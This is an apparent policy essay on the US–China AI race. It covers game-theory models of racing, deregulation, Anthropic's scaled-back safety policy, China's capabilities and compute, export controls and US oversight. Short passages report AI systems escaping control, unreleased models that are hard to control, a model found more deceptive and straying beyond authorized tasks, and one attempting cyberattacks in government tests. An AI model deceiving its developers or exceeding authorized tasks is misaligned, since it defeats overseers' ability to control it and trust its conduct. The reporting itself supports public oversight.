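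Extra teams usually add risk, but they can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

These percentages are not forecasts, since they follow from an invented scoring rule. But the leader's problem also applies outside the model, because a small lead leaves little room for caution, even for a team that would like to be careful. In the model, knowing more about a rival can make a team less careful. Yet secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, a conflict that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

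### A game for two countries

A simpler game shows when two countries would race and when they would hold back. Winning adds 10 to a country's payoff and losing subtracts 10. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from both countries' payoffs, and its probability is p if one country races and q if both do. When both race, each is equally likely to win, so the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing cancel out, leaving only the expected loss from a catastrophe. In each cell below, the first payoff is country A's and the second is country B's.

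| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10 − 100p, 10 − 100p |
| A races | 10 − 100p, −10 − 100p | −100q, −100q |

If B holds back, A does better by racing when 10 − 100p is more than 0, or when p is below 0.10. If B races, A also does better by racing when −100q is more than −10 − 100p, or when q exceeds p by less than 0.10.

| p | q | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Result |
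|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Both race |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | −5 | −25 | −20 | Both race or both hold back |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | −5 | −25 | −30 | Both hold back |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | −15 | −20 | One races, the other gives way |

With p at 0.05 and q at 0.10, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with −10 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

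If the risks rise to 0.15 and 0.20, neither country wants to race alone any more, but each still wants to race if the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual restraint is better for both, but mistrust stands in the way. A country loses 5 points by wrongly trusting its rival and the same by wrongly racing, so it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

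At 0.15 and 0.30, a second racer adds so much danger that holding back is better even when the rival races. The risk of one country racing alone is the same as in the previous case.

The last row is the game of chicken. Each side would like to be the only one racing, but would give way if it were sure the other would not. A country therefore benefits from convincing its rival that it will keep racing no matter what.

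Abraham and colleagues get only the first two results from their own model, because they assume that one reckless developer brings the whole risk. In the terms used here, q equals p, so joining a race adds no danger, and racing is always the best reply to racing. Their countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Here A − B is the advantage of arriving first, x is a careful country's chance of beating a reckless one, and c is the shared cost of reckless development. The left side is a country's expected gain from racing against a careful rival. If c exceeds this gain, restraint becomes possible but still depends on trust.

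*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, points out that whether mutual restraint can hold depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough that restraint can hold. How bad it is to lose does not affect this threshold, because nobody loses while both sides hold back.

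But the more a country fears losing, the more it must trust its rival before holding back. In the case with risks of 0.15 and 0.20, suppose that losing the race means losing 50 points instead of 10. Racing while the rival holds back still leaves a country 5 points worse off, but wrongly trusting the rival now leaves it 25 points worse off. It would need to be more than 83 percent sure that the rival will hold back, up from 50 percent. A government that dreads losing can therefore agree that both sides should stop and still reasonably refuse to go first.

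### What the game leaves out

This game assumes that both players know p and q and agree on them, but real governments don't. Suppose one believes the risks are 0.05 and 0.10, while the other believes they are 0.15 and 0.20. The optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist would prefer mutual restraint, but once it expects the optimist to race, its best choice is to race too. Because one optimist is enough to make both race, it matters who judges the danger in each capital and what evidence they see.

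*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the Armstrong model by letting a catastrophe be worse than losing. It assumes that a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing one. The results below are for a winner-take-all contest where luck plays a small part and the rivals are evenly matched, which real rivals rarely are. Under the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if a catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad.

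Now give one country a lead that would win it the contest 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower will race against a paused leader unless the figure exceeds 3.6. In between, the responsible leader stops and the follower tries to pass it. (In this model a country that "pauses" can still win, so the result describes slow and careful development better than a true moratorium. Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.)

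The AI race lasts years, so a repeated game describes it better than a single decision. In many repeated games, players cooperate because each can punish the other's cheating later. Abraham and colleagues find that this can work for AI too, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round and steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime. But the arrival of AGI ends the game, so the threat of later punishment weakens as AGI seems closer. This makes restraint harder to sustain as the need for it grows.

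The game gives mutual restraint a score of zero, which ignores the delay to any medicine and wealth the technology would bring. It also leaves out options between racing and stopping, such as spending more on safety while continuing development. Neither country is a single player, since a president facing an election and a company facing its investors may each want something that is bad for the country as a whole.

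### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the premises of those who favor it. The first premise is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states understand this and care above all about survival. The case for racing needs both premises, because losing would be tolerable if the first were false, and there would be no informed rival to beat if the second were.

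If both premises are true, a rival has strong reason to attack a project before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman see only three exceptions. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it isn't racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs enormous data centers. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race is very close, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. Spying could also erase the lead, but a rival that can't steal the work has more reason to use force.

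If the project survives all this, the system could still escape control, and one that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would then be a mortal threat to its owner. Such an advantage would probably require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. Even an obedient system would give overwhelming power to whoever commanded it, so a country that raced to defend democracy might lose it to a few of its own officials or executives.

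They conclude that the race is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They infer that checks on an agreement need not be perfect. However, the one-in-nine threshold depends on payoffs they chose as an illustration, and the game above required a chance of 50 or 83 percent.

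In another of their examples, the United States' decision depends on what it believes China will do. It thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that if it abstains, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with equally bad results. A government that cares only about its own survival would therefore build it. It would abstain if inspections could reduce the chance of China going ahead to below 10 percent.

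The argument succeeds against anyone who fully accepts both premises. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to give a large but not decisive advantage, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Their argument also requires the combined danger of war, loss of control and tyranny to outweigh the prize. The premises make that danger greater but do not establish how great it is. In the game above, an official who puts the risk of racing alone at 5 percent still races.

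### The case for staying ahead

The best argument for racing accepts that the technology is dangerous. A country can bind itself but not its rival, and it might not discover cheating in time. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it matters who does it and how far ahead they are. A developer with a one-year lead can spend months investigating a warning sign, which is impossible with a one-week lead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of it for extra alignment work. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

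The formal models partly support this. In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, so doubling the lead doubles that level. Roussel and colleagues also find that a clear leader is more willing to pause.

A country may also speed up because it fears what its rival would do with superintelligence. Besides the risk of losing control of the AI, an authoritarian state with superintelligence might be able to watch, manipulate and coerce people well enough to stay in power indefinitely. Someone who thinks this would be nearly as bad as extinction, and who doubts that Beijing would stop, can accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to prevent it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to a one-sided moratorium because it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba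 had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

Rendall and colleagues answer that a race carries a "triple risk": the United States might lose it, it might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI it produces. They find Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable but doubt his plan. For it to work, China would have to stand by while the United States pulled ahead, and then either accept American terms or be disarmed with bearable losses. The American government would also have to care enough about alignment to give up its lead for it, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional committee gives up none of its two-month lead. An American monopoly on advanced AI could also lead to dictatorship in the United States.

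The Armstrong model also offers less support for racing than it seems to. It treats each team's capability as fixed and, as Abraham and colleagues observe, does not cover the incentives behind decisions to invest. It shows that having a lead helps, but not that racing to get one does. If an American push makes China push harder, it may increase enmity without increasing the lead. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that talk of a race could persuade it to start.

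James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, gives grounds to question Rendall and colleagues' warning about war. He argues that even AGI would not allow a reliable first strike or a perfect defense against nuclear weapons, because defenders could use decoys, disperse their forces and find other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but AGI is also less valuable, which removes much of the reason to race. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, though they think a visible intelligence explosion could change that.

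The more a rival is racing in reaction to Washington, rather than for its own reasons, the weaker the case for seeking a lead. Some measures make sense either way. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to misalignment even without an agreement, as the United States once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on becoming hard to harm instead of trying to win or slow the race.

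### The race as an argument against regulation

Governments can also weaken their safety rules because of the race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safety oversight that might slow its AI companies. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, in advice to the White House, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

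Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safeguards for speed makes sense only if the speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and the lead adds more to security than the missing safeguards take away. He rejects all three claims. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, which suggests that leads do not last. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Without oversight, dangerous capabilities in cyberattack and biology reach adversaries sooner. If every country gives up safeguards for speed, all of them lose protection and none gains an advantage.

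Someone who expects AI to automate research can reply that even a lead of a few months may be decisive. Rapid diffusion also limits what rules that bind only American companies can achieve. If foreign developers match American models within months and publish the weights, the same capabilities remain available from abroad. As Abiri notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Evidence that a pollution standard leads to better cars is a poor guide to how much a developer loses by waiting two months for a safety test.

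These replies justify asking how much delay each rule causes and what it prevents. They do not justify removing rules in general, since publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident hardly delays anyone. Abiri, like Rendall and colleagues, also points out that much of the race talk comes from technology companies, which prefer less oversight. That is a reason to check the companies' claims about China, though the claims could still be true.

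### Competition at home

The teams in the Armstrong model can also be companies. The leading American companies are racing one another, under more immediate pressure than governments face. A company that falls behind may lose customers, investors and researchers within months, while a government may not know for years whether it has lost a strategic contest. Brundage says corner-cutting is already visible in the commercial sector. An agreement between the US and China would not remove this pressure unless it also bound the companies.

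The clearest public evidence that competition has changed a safety decision comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

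Anthropic's explanation resembles the game above, in that holding back alone had come to look worse than racing. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

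Anthropic (2026), the company's own longer account, gives further reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Policy in Washington had also shifted from safety towards competitiveness. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable foreign spies. Anthropic could have defined the policy's higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but said this would defeat the purpose.

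The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that blaming competitive pressure leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong", and that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment.

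Anthropic's own statement that competition weakened its promise is good evidence that it did. The evidence that competition changed the company's conduct is weaker, because Anthropic did not name a model that it would otherwise have paused, and a company with strong commercial reasons to continue would find competition a convenient explanation. Earlier in the policy's history, competition also encouraged safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, though doing so did not require anyone to stop development. Anthropic also says that it introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 alone and at reasonable cost.

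The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down by itself without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Trump administration resists such regulation on the grounds that the US might fall behind its competitors.

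## Is China racing for superintelligence, and how far behind is it?

The fear of falling behind assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence and could do so first. These assumptions need to be checked separately, because China's leaders might want superintelligence but be unable to build it, or Chinese companies might come close to building it while the leaders care mostly about factories.

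### What China's leaders say they want

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. China's main current AI policy is the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and government. Its adoption targets include getting AI devices and agents into more than 70 percent of their potential uses by 2027. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change.

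The current five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI. It says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit the state to a particular method. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may just mean software with many uses. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Speaking to the Politburo about AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance in chips and software, practical applications and the need to manage risks.

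Chinese state money mostly goes to the foundations of the industry. A national chip fund that opened in 2024 has 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China of 1 trillion yuan in support for AI. The bank planned to spread the money over five years, or about $28 billion a year for the whole supply chain. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford figures in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). That is about ten times the bank's yearly amount, though bank loans and equity investment are different kinds of money.

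Even the USCC, the congressional commission that wanted an American AGI program in 2024, now describes a Chinese strategy based on wide adoption rather than an AGI program. Its 2026 research paper says that Chinese developers give models away and charge little for their best products so that people everywhere adopt them. Wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring more adoption. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

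The heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, as their American rivals have, and Alibaba's has a roadmap to superintelligence. But the Chinese companies have much less to spend. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will be enough and thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

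### Did Americans invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, makes the best-known case against the idea that China is racing in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. He argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing one another. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

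Ó hÉigeartaigh also points out that many of these actors benefit from the story, and an article in Transformer gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would fall behind without billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Transformer isn't an independent source, since the article's writer and the site's editor wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but anyone can check the quotations.

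Whether Ó hÉigeartaigh is right depends on what China is doing. Official documents are limited evidence of its intentions, because they reveal only what Beijing wants people to read, and the AI Plus initiative would look the same if China also had a secret program. But a serious program would need enormous data centers and a large share of the country's best chips, which are much harder to hide.

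There is also some evidence of official interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to its development, though the Chinese term it used is ambiguous. Beijing has since warned its AI leaders against traveling to the United States and proposed limits on exporting frontier models. These steps suggest that it sees AI as more than an ordinary technology.

The most serious objection is that the argument may go out of date, because most of the evidence is about policy made before AI agents were doing much AI research. If Chinese leaders become convinced that research automation works, they could change course in months, and the companies that already want AGI would be ready to help. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts a version of this objection when he warns that American talk of a race could cause one.

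Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. Ferguson (2026), writing for the Hoover Institution, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between the superpowers. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, agrees that competition with China is real but doubts that it is a race to AGI that would give the winner a permanent advantage. The public evidence fits Graylin's description better. China is competing hard to build, sell and use AI, and some of its companies want superintelligence, but there is little sign that the state has made it a goal.

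### The measured gap

American officials also need to know how soon Chinese companies could match American ones, whatever Beijing wants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

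More recent estimates run from four to eight months. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most, though not all, of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* in The Decoder. In September, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware reported the same four-month figure from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

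The longest recent estimate of China's lag comes from the US government. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was only two months behind.

CAISI's method explains much of the difference. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

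1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts ability into points, with every 200 extra points tripling a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

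DeepSeek V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known tests, scoring 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems against GPT-5.5's 100 percent. It did much worse on tests whose questions are not public. On a programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are better evidence. CAISI is hardly neutral in a contest with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

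The same thing happened in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers, or weights). According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

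A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results of a joint British and American test of the model's hacking ability. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When tested on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models achieved on 20. The testers called these results preliminary, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on only one set of tasks. Still, a country worried about cyberwarfare should care more about this gap than about which models are better at building websites.

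### Why the gap is hard to read

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's figure was 2.7 percent in April 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and a record-low 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3 percent and called that the lowest on record. These figures do not measure the same thing. A percentage gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy. If one model answers 99 percent of the questions correctly and another answers 97 percent, they look almost equal, although the second makes three times as many mistakes.

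A lag measured in months is more informative, but it can stay the same while the gap in ability grows. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Both the four-month and seven-month figures can be right if the leaders had recently sped up, because they would then gain more points in the same four months.

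All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies use new models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Suppose Chinese models are four months behind public American ones, and an American company uses its best model internally for three months before release. The gap between the best internal models is then seven months if Chinese companies release theirs immediately, and six if they wait a month. For research automation, this gap matters more than the public one, because companies use their internal models to develop the next ones faster.

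In August 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters similarly suspected that the index understated the gap. A four-month lag implied that China already had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, and they did not think it did. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that China's best public models are four to eight months behind America's, and somewhat further behind American companies' private models.

### How much compute China has

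In *AI 2027*, China has 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its authors still considered this reasonable in August 2026 but admitted that they did not really know. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gives a more systematic estimate, based on public information about roughly 500 large AI computing clusters. As of March 2025, China had about 15 percent of these clusters' total performance and the United States about 75 percent. The data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their chips. The clusters were also counted by location, so China's share leaves out data centers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

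The Epoch AI figures below for the compute used for individual models give a different view. Epoch AI labels all of them speculative except the one for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it considers likely.

| Model | Company | Release | Training operations | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
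| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Moonshot came within five points of GPT-5 three months later, using about a sixteenth of the compute. Chinese engineers have become very good at saving compute because they have so little of it. Followers also have an easier job, since they know what works and can learn from the leader's published models. American officials accuse some Chinese companies of copying American models directly. Moonshot's result is therefore poor evidence that China could take the lead with so little compute. Compute would matter even more if AI did the research, because it would limit how many AIs could work on it and how many experiments they could run.

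### Export controls, tightened and loosened

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's access to compute. The Commerce Department scores chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Data center chips that score 4,800 or more generally need a license for sale to China. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A second set of controls limits sales of chip-making machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, and it cannot sell them to China.

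President Trump first tightened these controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 the administration required a license for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. In July it decided to let sales resume, which angered many of Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, on conditions that included giving the US government 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has the same score as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. Rendall and colleagues see this repeated loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Other restrictions continued to tighten. In April 2026, as Zhang (2026) notes, US regulators put stricter rules on Chinese laboratories that test electronics.

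A disagreement about AGI underlies the reversals. If AGI is close and the winner takes everything, every chip sold to China is a danger, but if it is far off, the United States may do better by making the world depend on American chips. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, took the second view, while Anthropic has argued for tight controls. Critics of the controls also warn that shortages push China to develop its own chips. Fair Observer's *How the GAIN AI Act Could Hand the AI Hardware Race* (2025) makes this argument against a bill that would give American buyers priority.

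In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, the *Financial Times* reported. Giving up compute now to help domestic chipmakers makes sense for a government planning for a decade or more, but a government that expected superintelligence within two years would want every chip it could get.

Smuggling weakens the export controls, but nobody knows by how much. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists of court cases, resellers' advertisements and journalists' interviews. In December 2025 the US Justice Department revealed one network that had exported, or tried to export, at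 least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips.

China's own chips are improving, but it can't make enough of them. Huawei designs the leading ones, and Chinese factories have to make them without ASML's best machines. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions a year. If Kessler was right, the median estimate of chips smuggled into China would equal more than two-thirds of Huawei's output. But he had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and China has since invested heavily in new production, so his figure is more useful as a starting point than as a current estimate.

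### How Beijing oversees its own developers

Beijing regulates its AI companies more closely than Washington does, mainly to control what the public sees. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The chatbot's output must reflect "core socialist values". A technical standard lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. The company must compile at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

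These tests would do little to detect a misaligned model that was careful about politics. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese company could use a powerful model for its own research without registering it. A national safety framework updated in September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is non-binding guidance. Safeguards against hacking are also looser than the amount of regulation suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests.

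The state can also control companies informally. It can tell them which chips to buy and tell their leaders where not to travel. According to press reports in 2025, officials feared that AI experts travelling abroad might reveal secrets or be detained by the United States. The Communist Party can also put pressure on founders directly, as it did in the crackdown on the technology industry that began in 2020. Beijing would face fewer legal obstacles than Washington if it decided to take over a frontier project.

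### Military use and the missing merger

The People's Liberation Army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, plan operations and control groups of drones. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the army had adapted an open-weight model from the American company Meta to gather and process intelligence. Reuters later found Chinese military purchasing notices that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Research papers and purchasing notices are good evidence of what the army wants and has tried, but much weaker evidence of what its units can do in the field. None of these uses requires AGI, so a growing military role for AI does not by itself mean that China is racing towards it.

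Nothing public suggests that China has begun to merge its AI companies, as it does in *AI 2027*. Transformer found no concerted government effort to centralize compute, and Chinese AI companies still compete for customers, staff and investors. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it promised to publish the model's weights on July 27. A government gathering its best models into a secret national project would be very unlikely to allow that.

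Beijing proposed export limits in November. If they cover open-weight releases, Chinese developers might keep their best models inside the country, and foreign governments would lose their easiest way to find out how good those models are.

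## What can the US government see and demand of AI developers?

US officials can download and test an open-weight Chinese model on the day it is released. They have no such access to the best American models, which stay on company servers for weeks or months before release, and some are never released. Officials learn about such a model when the company tells them, an employee leaks information, or the model does something that outsiders notice.

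### Models that outsiders never see

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, according to the November 24 Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that are difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

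These sources are anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But some of the evidence is public, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician produced the proof using an unreleased "research" version of Claude that the public cannot test.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the developer decides whether to release a model. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI ran the tests and set the pass mark itself, and its choice looks cautious. But a company that shelves a release can still use the model for its own work.

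Using a dangerous model only inside the company would keep it away from criminals but would not prevent its theft or escape. The government would also know less about it, because most American oversight begins at or near release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

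The federal government once required developers to report on AI models still in training. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds its text under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Under the Defense Production Act, the order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests.

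Compute is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, the order would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, although the two models scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That left CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, with voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to therustproof's blog post *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026). CAISI can test what a company gives it and report what it finds, but it cannot demand a model or stop a release, so the post exaggerates when it calls CAISI a "federal gatekeeper". IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority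 to advise senior officials directly.

According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the White House returned to the subject because models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, 2026, but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. On June 2, Trump signed what BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, calls a scaled-back version of the draft.

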